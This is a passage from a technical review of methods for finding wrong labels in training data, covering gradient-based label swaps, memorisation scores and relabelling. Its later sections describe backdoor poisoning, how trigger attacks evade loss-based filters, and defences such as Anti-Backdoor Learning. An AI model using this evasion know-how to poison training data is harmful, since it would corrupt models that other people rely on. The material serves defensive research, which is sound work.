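Li and colleagues look at earlier layers and discard the size of the gradient altogether. Their method monitors output projections in the last four blocks of the network, about 2.95 million parameters in ViT-S. Each projection is a weight matrix that acts at every position t in the image, and its gradient for one example is

Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ,

where a_t is the input to the projection and δ_t is the error signal that backpropagation returns to its output. The inputs depend on what is in the image, while the pattern of the errors depends on the label. Fitting the label makes all the errors smaller but need not change their pattern much. The method therefore takes the absolute value of every gradient entry and divides by their sum:

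q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / ‖g_i(y)‖₁,

where g_i(y) is the gradient of example i with label y. Li and colleagues call the result the gradient allocation. Let μ_c be the average allocation of all examples labelled c. The allocation margin of example i under label y is

m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − max_{c≠y} cos(q_i(y), μ_c),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. (Example i does not count towards the average for its own label.) To test a label, the method finds the other class whose average is closest, gives the example that label instead and recomputes its gradient. It flags the example if the margin is higher with the new label.

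A made-up layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what this does. Suppose the absolute inputs are in proportions 0.9 to 0.1 for pictures of cats and 0.1 to 0.9 for dogs, and the absolute errors are in proportions 0.8 to 0.2 for the label "cat" and 0.2 to 0.8 for "dog". If nearly all labels are right, a picture of a cat gives:

| Label | Allocation | Cosine with "cat" average | Cosine with "dog" average | Margin |
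|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.18, 0.02, 0.72, 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| Cat | 0.72, 0.08, 0.18, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When labelled "dog", the picture does not closely resemble either class. Relabelling it as a cat raises the margin from −0.25 to 0.90, so the method flags it. If training made every error a thousand times smaller, the numbers in the table would not change.

On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, this label-swap score had an AUC of 0.965 under the fully fitted ViT-S. Without the division by the sum, the AUC fell to 0.784. A cosine does not depend on vector length, so the division can affect the score only through the class averages, where it stops a few examples with large gradients from dominating. Keeping the signs of the gradient entries reduced the AUC to 0.765.

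Earlier blocks matter because fitting changes them less. Across the 11 ViT-S settings, a version of the test using only the classifier's final layer had an average AUC of 0.957 after 2 epochs and 0.654 after 40. The final AUC was 0.932 with the last block alone and 0.958 with four blocks.

### Comparison with other scores

Averaging AUC separately for each kind of data shows where the label swap helps most. Every score in this table uses only the final model, except TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints. The feature margin is the same margin computed on the final features instead of the gradients.

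| Score | Images, symmetric noise (10 settings) | Images, human or web labels (12 settings) | Text (9 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.873 | 0.809 | 0.564 |
| Gradient norm | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.557 |
| Feature margin | 0.926 | 0.856 | 0.578 |
| Label swap | 0.989 | 0.916 | 0.723 |
| TracIn | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.760 |

The label swap beat every other final-model score in all 22 image settings and all nine text settings. It also beat TracIn in all ten image settings with symmetric noise, but TracIn did better in nine of the twelve with human or web labels, which are more realistic. The difference between the two was not statistically significant over all 22 image settings.

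The plain loss at epoch 2, shown in the first table, has a higher AUC than the label swap on the final ViT-S for every set of labels in that table except 60% symmetric noise. The label swap is therefore mainly useful when no early checkpoint exists.

Confident learning, which checks each example using predictions from models that did not train on it, had an average AUC of 0.969 over the 11 ViT-S settings, compared with 0.958 for the label swap. This difference was not significant either. Of the examples the label swap flagged, 94% were corrupted, compared with 85% for confident learning. The label swap took 14 seconds to check 5,000 examples and needed no extra training.

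The methods differed more under asymmetric noise. In the tests described earlier, where 40% of the labels in the affected classes moved to one similar class, the label swap had an AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100. TracIn scored 0.909 and 0.709, the final loss scored 0.809 and 0.590, and confident learning did about as well as TracIn. A network learns this consistent error early and in every fold, which makes both TracIn and confident learning less accurate. The label swap still works, presumably because the mislabelled pictures produce the inputs typical of their true class. The class averages remain useful even when most labels in a class are wrong, as long as the errors are spread over many classes. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the label swap had an AUC of 0.995 under ViT-S. The averages would probably be misleading if pictures from one other class outnumbered the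 correctly labelled ones.

### Counting and removing the wrong labels

The share of flagged examples also serves as an estimate of the noise rate. If a share f is flagged with precision P, then fP of all examples are correctly flagged. This must equal ρR, where ρ is the true noise rate and R the recall, so

f = ρR/P.

The estimated noise rate is correct if recall equals precision, and too low if recall is lower than precision. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the final ViT-S had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97, so the method estimated a noise rate of 28.9% when the true rate was 39.4%. The estimate was closer with symmetric noise, at 19.4% compared with a true rate of 20.3%. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the method estimated only 19.2% when the true rate was 41.3%.

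Many of the errors the method misses on CIFAR-100 are confusions between similar classes. Of the wrong human labels in that dataset, 35% name a close relative of the true class, such as another kind of tree. The method found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. Since nearly all of its flags on CIFAR were correct, its estimate of the noise rate is a reasonable lower bound, but a low estimate from a fitted model doesn't mean that the labels are clean.

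Retraining without the flagged examples repaired most of the damage. Averaged over the 11 ViT-S settings, test accuracy was:

| Examples removed before retraining | Test accuracy | Wrong labels among those removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | – |
| Highest final loss | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| Label-swap flags | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Confident-learning flags | 90.3% | 84.6% |

Using the final loss to choose which examples to remove, and removing as many as the label swap had flagged, raised accuracy by 8.5 points. This shows that the final loss is still useful for ranking examples if another method determines how many to remove. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every setting.

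The method also proposes the class it swapped in as a replacement label. In the settings where Li and colleagues knew the true classes, the replacement was right for a median of 73% of wrong labels, with a range of 39 to 93% across settings. The replacements are useful as suggestions to a human checker but too unreliable for automatic relabelling.

### Text, larger models and training from scratch

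The weaker results on text have at least one mathematical cause. With only two classes, the error vectors p − e_y for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. Relabelling an example therefore flips the sign of every gradient entry and rescales them all by the same factor. The absolute values and the division remove both changes, so the allocation is the same under either label. Swapping the label then adds no information, leaving only the comparison with the class averages. The AUC averaged 0.68 in the four settings with two classes (film reviews and pairs of questions) and 0.76 in the five with three or four. The two-class effect cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.76 is still well below the image results.

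Flagging worsened more than ranking did. With about 40% of the labels wrong, the share of flagged examples fell to between 1% and 12% in eight of the nine text settings. It was 25% in the ninth, but three of the five runs in that setting had not fitted the wrong labels.

The largest model tested was Qwen3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters. On news articles with human labels, the label swap had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.654 for the final loss and 0.838 for TracIn. Checking 5,000 articles took 16 minutes. These results are encouraging, but the model is small by current standards and the task has only four classes.

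All of these networks were pretrained, which may matter a great deal because the method relies on earlier blocks that still respond to what is in the image. A network trained from scratch on noisy labels learns every layer from those labels, and might change the earlier blocks more to fit them. There appears to be no independent replication yet, nor any test of the label swap on networks trained from scratch.

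### Small changes to the weights

Another way to examine a fitted label is to change the weights slightly and see whether its loss stays low. *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus* (2019) used a similar idea during training, keeping only examples whose loss was low under several perturbed versions of the network's predictions. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, apply it to a finished model. They draw weights w near the trained weights w* with a probability density proportional to

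exp(−βL(w) − κ‖w − w*‖²/2),

where L is the total training loss, β controls how strongly the sampling avoids weights with a high loss, and κ how closely it stays to w*. The score of example i is the variance of its loss ℓ_i(w) over these draws.

Small changes to the weights should alter the output more for a wrong label than for a correct one, because fitting a wrong label requires memorised details to outweigh the features shared with other examples. Suppose a correct label has an output of 4 in its favour, of which 3 comes from shared features and 1 from details of the image. A mislabelled image can have the same output, but only if memorised details contribute 7 to outweigh the 3 against its label. Both labels then have a logistic loss of 0.018. If small weight changes independently alter each contribution by about 20%, the standard deviation of the output is 0.63 for the correct label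 and 1.52 for the wrong one. When the output falls by one standard deviation, the losses rise to 0.034 and 0.081 respectively. The wrong label's loss therefore stays low over a narrower region of nearby weight settings.

The sampling strengthens this effect. It tends to avoid damage to a shared feature, which raises the loss of many examples, but damage to a memorised detail has little effect on other examples. The 2023 paper *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* offers some support. It reports that removing fewer than ten neurons changed the prediction for over 90% of memorised examples, and that this reduced accuracy on other data less than removing the neurons behind a clean example's prediction.

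The argument depends on the network being nonlinear. In a linear or kernel model that fits its targets exactly under squared loss, a given change in the weights shifts the predictions by the same amount whatever the targets were. The variance would then depend only on the inputs and could not be used to tell wrong labels from right ones.

Adam and colleagues tested the score on Inception-v1, an image network trained to convergence on ImageNet after they had mislabelled 1,000 random images. The average variance was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others, and ranking by variance gave an AUC of 0.958. They give no AUC for the plain loss of the same model, so it is unclear how much the sampling added. They also tested only random wrong labels, at a very low noise rate. At this AUC, finding 90% of the 1,000 wrong labels among 1.28 million training images could easily mean flagging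 more than 100,000 correct ones.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) perturbs the input instead of the weights. A network was trained on MNIST, with 1% of the labels wrong, until it fitted every label. The wrongly labelled images were then among those whose loss curved most sharply around the input. This is again consistent with a memorised label being a narrow exception.

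Sampling weights takes a lot of computation. A related ImageNet experiment by Adam and colleagues, with 10,000 images, took three hours on four A100 graphics cards. The results also depend on how close the sampled weights stay to the trained ones, and this setting would be hard to tune for error detection without some labels already known to be wrong.

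## Rare and difficult examples that look corrupted

An example that the model has not memorised has a high loss when the rest of the training data does not predict its label. This happens with a cat labelled "dog", but also with a correctly labelled hairless cat if the dataset has no other hairless cats.

In the kernel model with five examples, a mislabelled example and a correctly labelled but unusual one can produce identical losses. When the fifth label was flipped from +1 to −1, that example had a leave-one-out residual of −1.8. If +1 means "dog" and the fifth picture is instead a real cat that looks like a dog, the label −1 is correct, but the residual and the losses during training are the same as before. This is because the similarities and labels have not changed, and the calculation does not use the true class.

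### Memorised examples with correct labels

The memorisation score also can't always distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. It measures how much more often models predict an example's label when the example is in their training set than when it is held out. Since networks fit nearly all their training labels, the score is roughly 1 minus the accuracy on the example when it is held out. A mislabelled image and a correctly labelled image of the only hairless cat in the dataset can both score close to 1.

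Feldman and Zhang tested Feldman's theory of why networks memorise. In the theory, the data come from many subpopulations, often so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. A learning algorithm can't determine whether such an example is labelled correctly. Ignoring all these labels would reduce accuracy on every rare subpopulation, so when the data are mostly clean, fitting all the labels, including the wrong ones, gives better accuracy.

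Estimating the score by leaving out one example at a time would take about 5 million training runs for 50,000 examples, even to reach a standard deviation of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, with 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each ImageNet picture was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on a picture estimates its score, so the same models provide estimates for every picture, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.05.

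On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Most of their labels are probably right. In the study of test-set errors described earlier, reviewers confirmed 585 wrong labels among 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. At that rate the training set would have about 2,900 errors, or 16% of the memorised images even if every error were among them. (The reviewers' count is a lower bound.)

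On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Some of the memorised images have wrong labels, and removing those should raise accuracy, so this modest difference probably understates how much the correctly labelled ones help.

Feldman and Zhang showed the benefit more clearly with a narrower test. They looked for memorised training images that each raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image of the same class by at least 0.15. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy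 from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were different photographs that looked alike.

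### The cost of flagging the whole group

Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 examples have wrong labels, another 1,500 are rare but correct, and the two groups have similar losses. Flagging all 2,500 catches every wrong label with a precision of 40%, and deleting them removes every rare example from the data. Deleting 2,500 examples at random would remove only about 75 of the rare ones.

The AUC is 0.985 despite this low precision, because 47,500 ordinary examples rank below all the wrong labels and only 1,500 sound examples tie with them. Flagging only 1,000 examples from the top group would still give a precision of 40%, since it would catch about 400 wrong labels and 600 rare examples.

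### Human errors and synthetic noise

The overlap between the losses of mislabelled and difficult examples depends on the kind of label error. Symmetric noise is the easy case because most of its errors are implausible, such as a frog labelled "truck". In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) compared it with more realistic noise on images from 100 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. To create the realistic noise, they averaged the confusion matrices of four pretrained networks and changed labels to classes that these networks tend to confuse with the correct ones. After 40 epochs, the losses of right and wrong labels were better separated with 80% symmetric noise than with 50% realistic noise.

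Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, created image-dependent errors by sampling wrong labels from a network trained on clean data. On pathology images, the best test accuracy that ordinary training reached at any epoch was 93.8% with 50% symmetric noise and 76.6% with 50% image-dependent noise. Their symmetric noise can draw the correct label again, so somewhat fewer than 50% of those labels were wrong. These figures show how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy, not how well the wrong labels could be detected.

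In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels*, Li and colleagues removed examples from several datasets with similar noise rates. The table gives the share of removed examples whose labels really were wrong:

| Labels | Noise rate | Removed for highest final loss | Removed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 74.9% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator | 17% | 69.1% | 93.5% |
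| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| Food photographs, web labels | 18% | 56.4% | 44.7% |

On CIFAR-10, human errors made only a small difference. On the food photographs, more than half of the examples that confident learning removed were correctly labelled. This may be due as much to the images as to the errors, because many of the 101 dishes look alike. Retraining without the removed photographs still raised test accuracy from 80.3% to 82.3%, so a filter can improve average accuracy even when it deletes many correct examples.

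After longer training, fewer difficult examples look corrupted, but fewer mislabelled ones do too. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the label-swap test flagged 9.0% of the images after 2 epochs and 1.0% after 40. Most of the early flags were on images the network hadn't learned yet. At that stage, the test flagged 65% of the images the network misclassified and 3.6% of the others. With human labels, of which 41.3% were wrong, the flagged share fell from 40.3% to 19.2% over the same period.

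### Images without one right label

Some images are so ambiguous that people disagree about them. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues trained networks on these images, using the label of one randomly chosen annotator for each. Of the labels they used, 5.2% differed from the official class. Of these differing labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the official class, compared with 10% of the labels that matched it.

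These figures imply that about 13% of the images were contested in this sense. Flagging all of them would catch 62% of the errors, but about three-quarters of the flagged labels would be correct. The label-swap test on the fully fitted ViT-S found only 11 to 18% of the wrong labels on contested images, compared with 39% of those on other images.

Many of these images may have no single correct label. Suppose that 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A model that predicts these proportions exactly gives the label "cat" a loss of 0.51 and "dog" a loss of 0.92. Neither loss can fall without the other rising. The average loss over annotators is 0.67, which is the entropy of the votes and the lowest average any model can reach. A loss of 0.92 would be suspicious for a clear photograph, but here it is only 0.25 above that average. LiNC corrects for this by subtracting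 the entropy of the prediction from the loss, provided the model's predicted probabilities reflect the uncertainty. With several labels per image, one can also train on the vote shares directly.

Other images belong to none of the available classes. Ortego and colleagues' detector flagged 17% of the images in WebVision, a collection gathered from web searches, and the examples they show are mainly of this kind. Such images can still help a network learn. In their ImageNet experiments, mixup training reached 60.6% accuracy when 50% of the images were replaced with pictures from similar classes outside the dataset, and 52.0% when 50% of the labels were changed to similar classes within it.

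### Which classes a loss filter removes

Average accuracy can hide the loss of an entire class. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained small classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights they kept fixed. The data were skin-lesion images with eight diagnoses, the commonest of which had 54 times as many images as the rarest. They changed labels to similar diagnoses at a rate of 40% and measured how many test images of each diagnosis the classifiers recognised. The agreement filter in the table keeps only examples whose labels match a classifier's prediction, then trains another classifier on those:

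| Diagnosis, from most to fewest training images | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus (mole) | 67.4% | 82.5% | 58.2% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 48.6% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| Melanoma | 44.2% | 56.6% | 55.8% |
| Benign keratosis | 39.4% | 44.7% | 38.4% |
| Actinic keratosis | 54.9% | 13.2% | 50.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 52.6% | 0% | 55.5% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50.0% | 0% | 57.2% |
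| Vascular lesion | 71.6% | 0% | 85.3% |
| Average over diagnoses | 53.6% | 35.1% | 56.7% |

Co-teaching, which trains on the examples with the lowest losses in each batch, never recognised three of the eight diagnoses, one of them a malignant cancer. Its overall accuracy was still 68.1%, because the common diagnoses dominate that figure. The agreement filter also discards examples but kept all eight diagnoses, so filtering does not inevitably lose some of them.

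Li and Wang blame the combination of class imbalance, asymmetric noise and a single loss ranking for all classes. With 40% symmetric noise on the same images, Co-teaching reached 50.5%, against 45.4% for ordinary training. On blood-cell images with a much milder imbalance, it reached 94.1% under asymmetric noise, against 82.3% for ordinary training. These results fit their explanation, although the blood cells are also much easier to classify. A version of Co-teaching that ranks losses separately within each class would test the explanation more directly.

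They overstate the problem when they also argue that loss is unreliable here because the loss distributions of right and wrong labels overlap by 53 to 61%. If the two groups are equally large, the best threshold still classifies about 70% of the examples correctly at an overlap of 61%. When they selected the same number of examples by loss and by agreement, 95.2% of the labels in the low-loss selection were correct under symmetric noise, compared with 82.2% in the agreement selection. Under asymmetric noise, the figures were 82.2% and 79.2%. A low-loss selection can still leave out whole classes, even when more of its labels are correct overall.

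The same thing could happen within a class, where a table of diagnoses would not reveal it. If most melanoma images show light skin, a filter might delete many of the images showing dark skin while barely changing the size of the class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that a minority group might disappear from filtered data, but does not measure this effect. Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorisation to harm under-represented groups most.

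### Ranking within groups and looking again

Ranking examples by loss within each class stops common classes from crowding out rare ones. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) does this for radar images, fitting a separate mixture model to each class because the loss distributions differ. Ma and colleagues use class-specific thresholds in a method that improved results on medical datasets with real labelling errors, though they also changed other parts of the training. Separate rankings protect only recorded groups, so an unrecorded rare kind of melanoma is still at the top of the melanoma list.

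Another remedy is to recheck the rejected examples once the model has improved. Bai and Liu's *Me-Momentum* stops training early and keeps the examples whose labels match the network's predictions. It continues training on these, then checks the whole dataset again, and some difficult examples that resemble the kept ones now match too. After several rounds, a new network starts from random weights and trains on the examples kept so far. In tests with 40% noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each series of rounds recovered more examples, but a slightly larger share of those kept had wrong labels. Restarting raised the share of correct labels again but lost a few examples.

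This can rescue a rare example only if others resemble it. The masking that hid two near-identical photographs with the same wrong label would equally protect two correctly labelled photographs of an unusual cat, but a single photograph of that cat would have no protection. Many of the valuable images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs probably lack protection too, since most of the affected test images depended on only one training image.

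The training record can help with examples that are difficult but not unique, because networks usually agree with their labels for part of the run. In their work on signed entropy, Li and colleagues show that entropy alone, without checking for this agreement, could not separate a naevus wrongly labelled "melanoma" from a correctly labelled but difficult naevus. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) adds a similar check to existing selection methods to recover correct examples from the high-loss group.

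### Relabelling and human review

Replacing suspicious labels with the model's predictions keeps the images, but it is the worst treatment for rare examples. The model flags them precisely because it predicts another class, so relabelling turns a right label into a wrong one. In the earlier example with 2,500 flagged examples, suppose the prediction is right for 73% of the wrong labels, the median for the label-swap method. The outcomes are then:

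| Treatment of the 2,500 flagged examples | Wrong labels in the data | Rare examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Delete them | 0 | 0 |
| Use the model's predictions | 1,770 | 0 |
| Human review, 10% mistakes | 250 | 1,350 |
| Human review, 25% mistakes | 625 | 1,125 |

Relabelling corrects 730 errors and creates 1,500 new ones. Pickler and colleagues note more generally that relabelling may fail to correct errors or may introduce new ones, although their benchmark assumes that every detected error gets its true label.

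Like DivideMix, Ortego and colleagues' method discards only the label and keeps the image. On WebVision, it reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training and 80.8% for mixup. But on CIFAR-100 without added noise, mixup alone did better. They take this as a sign that the discarded labels included useful ones from difficult images.

Human review is the only treatment in the table that removes errors without giving up most of the rare examples. It requires checking 5% of the dataset here, and its value depends on the reviewers' reliability. The 25% row matches the error rate of single annotators on the contested CIFAR-10H images, the kind a loss filter tends to flag for review. Having several people review each image would reduce careless mistakes. If they still disagree, their votes can serve as the training target, so nobody has to decide which label is right.

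## Poisoned examples, which can have low loss

Filtering by loss can wrongly flag a rare but correct example because it has little in common with the rest of the data. It can also miss backdoor examples, which usually have wrong labels but share a trigger that predicts those labels perfectly. If there are enough of them, the trigger is one of the easiest patterns to learn, and the network fits the poisoned examples before most clean ones. A filter that keeps the examples with the lowest loss will then keep the poisoned ones.

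The kernel model used earlier shows how this depends on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose that 20 pictures of dogs have the label "dog" and a similarity of 0.2 to one another. Some further pictures of dogs contain a trigger and have the label "cat". Their similarity to the ordinary dogs is also 0.2, but because of the trigger their similarity to one another is 0.9. At t = 0.3, the residuals are, in absolute size:

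| Pictures with the trigger | Residual, clean | Residual, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

A single picture with the trigger behaves like any other mislabelled example. When there are ten, the poisoned pictures have lower loss than the ordinary dogs, despite being outnumbered two to one. Ranking by highest loss then has an AUC of 0.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

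Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the same reversal in real networks. They made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the training images poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small WideResNet on each. With every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones in the first few epochs. With six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and two attacks that target the network's internal features.

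The loss fell faster for more reliable attacks. With BadNets, the sticker-like trigger described earlier, it also fell faster at higher poisoning rates, as in the kernel model. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or requires many more poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the examples with the lowest loss after about five epochs fails as a defence. First, the loss curves are averages, and some poisoned examples still have a high loss. Some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so a filter that misses 2% of 5,000 may leave enough for the attack to work. Second, many clean examples also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. Deleting poisoned examples also does not repair the model used to find them, because their loss is low only once that model has begun to learn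 the backdoor.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore has two stages. For the first 20 epochs, it minimises

average over all examples of sign(ℓ_i − γ)·ℓ_i, with γ = 0.5,

where ℓ_i is the loss of example i. When the loss is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. When it is below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean examples therefore stay around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the label, while those of poisoned examples fall well below it. The formula itself treats both kinds of example alike and does not guarantee this separation. Li and colleagues attribute it to the speed at which the network learns the trigger.

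At the end of this stage, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. With BadNets, raising the threshold γ from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.5 increased the share of these images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%. The share rose from 21% to 100% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on a dataset of traffic signs.

Even at perfect precision, 500 images are only a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. The second stage uses them differently. After 60 epochs of ordinary training on the whole dataset, ABL spends the last 20 epochs minimising

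average loss of the other examples − average loss of the isolated examples.

This raises the loss of the isolated examples, so the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. The remaining 4,500 poisoned examples depend on the same link, which is why a small sample can be enough.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 3.0%. Across ten attacks, it cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, though one attack that combines ordinary image content into a trigger still worked 29.8% of the time. On unpoisoned data, ABL lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. When 50% of the training data was poisoned, the four attacks tested succeeded 5 to 27% of the time against ABL, but at 70%, two of them succeeded more than 60% of the time.

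### When keeping the low-loss examples worked

Trimmed loss minimisation, the loop that repeatedly retrains on the examples with the lowest loss, should make a backdoor worse if poisoned examples have a low loss. Yet Shen and Sanghavi reported that it was effective against one. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-16, but their settings differed in other ways:

| | Shen and Sanghavi | Li and colleagues |
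|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 250 (about 0.5%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Attacks | Simple watermark | Nine, including BadNets |
| Measure | Accuracy on the given labels | Average loss |
| Fitted first | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |

Li and colleagues note that the earlier study covered only simple BadNets-type attacks. That can't be the full explanation, because in their own experiments BadNets was one of the six attacks whose poisoned examples had near-zero loss after two epochs. The twentyfold difference in the number of poisoned images seems more important, although neither study tested this directly. ABL also stopped BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%, so if the signal does change direction, it probably does so at lower rates or depending on the trigger.

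A backdoor can remain harmful at a lower poisoning rate. At 0.5%, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues compared still succeeded almost every time. The theory behind trimmed loss minimisation does not cover these attacks, because it assumes that only the targets are wrong, whereas a trigger changes the inputs.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate doesn't know which end of the loss ranking to inspect. Deleting both ends would remove many of the easiest clean examples as well as the rare and difficult ones. If a dataset contains both ordinary label errors and a backdoor, keeping only the low-loss examples to remove the errors could increase the share of poison in what is left.

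### Later tests of low-loss isolation

ABL needs only a small, pure sample of poisoned examples, but using low loss to find all of them is harder. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, tested this on CIFAR-10, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5%. Over seven attacks, ABL's isolation step found an average of 90.6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 1.07% of the clean ones. At 5% poisoning, these rates imply a precision of about 82%. Chen, Wu and Zhou attribute the misses partly to differences in average loss between classes, which are also a problem when all classes are ranked together to find ordinary label errors.

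Chen and colleagues use the loss only to choose two starting groups. They take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. Their method then finds the parts of the network that respond most differently to the two groups and uses them to divide the whole dataset. After each pass, the examples that look clean join the clean group. In a model trained after one pass, the BadNets trigger still worked 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% after two passes. The full method caught 99.95% of the poisoned examples and flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

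Even when Chen and colleagues filled 80% of the starting sample of suspected images with clean ones, the method caught at least 99.7% of the poisoned images from each of five attacks. This suggests that low loss is more useful for finding a few examples of a trigger than for separating all the poisoned examples from the clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes several other defences that build on ABL's isolation step.

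A wider range of attacks shows where the low-loss signal weakens. *RPP* (2026), which introduces a different detection method, includes ABL in its comparison:

| Attack | Poisoned examples flagged by ABL | Clean examples flagged by ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.4% | 3.9% |
| Adaptive patch | 55.8% | 3.6% |
| ISSBA | 52.8% | 3.5% |
| Adaptive blend | 50.2% | 3.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 20.3% | 1.7% |
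| Narcissus | 1.8% | 2.8% |

ISSBA uses a different trigger for each image, so its examples may have less in common. Varying the trigger can't be enough by itself to evade ABL, because the Dynamic attack also does this and ABL caught 93% of its examples in Chen and colleagues' tests. The two adaptive attacks are designed to avoid detection. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus leave the labels correct, and ABL flagged a smaller share of the Narcissus examples than of the clean ones. ASSET, another method in the comparison, found 92.1% of the Narcissus examples while flagging 4.3% of the clean data.

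*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples have about the same loss as poisoned ones after training, although most of the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned. Its method therefore concentrates the poison in steps. The first step keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. If this half contains all the poison, the poisoning rate doubles. Training then raises the loss on the other half, which is mostly clean, so the model performs much worse on clean images but keeps the backdoor. The 10,000 examples that then have the lowest loss have a much higher poisoning rate and form the basis for the next split. The aim is to produce a reference model that has learned the backdoor and can pick out poisoned examples before a clean model is trained.

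*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses the loss as a proxy for the model's certainty. The model is certain about poisoned examples and uncertain about difficult clean ones, so a defence can look for training data among the uncertain examples. The small-loss criterion does the opposite and would discard many of these examples as probable label errors. The method also doesn't select equal numbers from each class, because this could force it to include poisoned examples from the target class. Keeping a fixed share of each class can therefore weaken a backdoor defence, even though ranking within classes protects rare classes from a label-noise filter.

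### Poison with correct labels

A model can fit a correctly labelled poisoned image like any other image of its class, so the loss need not be unusually low or high. Two of the attacks that Li and colleagues used leave the labels correct. The loss on the poisoned images fell almost to zero within two epochs for one of these attacks but not for the other.

Some attacks have no trigger. They slightly alter correctly labelled training images so that the model later misclassifies one chosen test image. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, examined 500 such images in CIFAR-10. Only about 8% of them were responsible for the attack's success when a network trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer trained, on top of pretrained features.

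The effective poisoned images did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence. At different times in training, they lay inside their own class, inside the class of the targeted image or near the boundary between the two. Dropping the examples with the highest loss removed more clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisoned ones.

An example's loss does not determine the direction of its gradient. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the labels of two examples, both have a loss of 0.22, but their last-layer gradients point in different directions if their features do. An attack depends on these directions, so it can succeed even if every poisoned example has an ordinary loss.

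Yang and colleagues therefore compare gradients instead. They found that after a few epochs, the gradients of the effective images differed from one another and from those of their own class. Their defence groups the examples in each class by gradient and drops any example that is alone in its group. It stopped several attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. But a rare, correct example might also have an isolated gradient, so this filter probably removes some of the same valuable examples as a high-loss filter.

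### What certified defences bound

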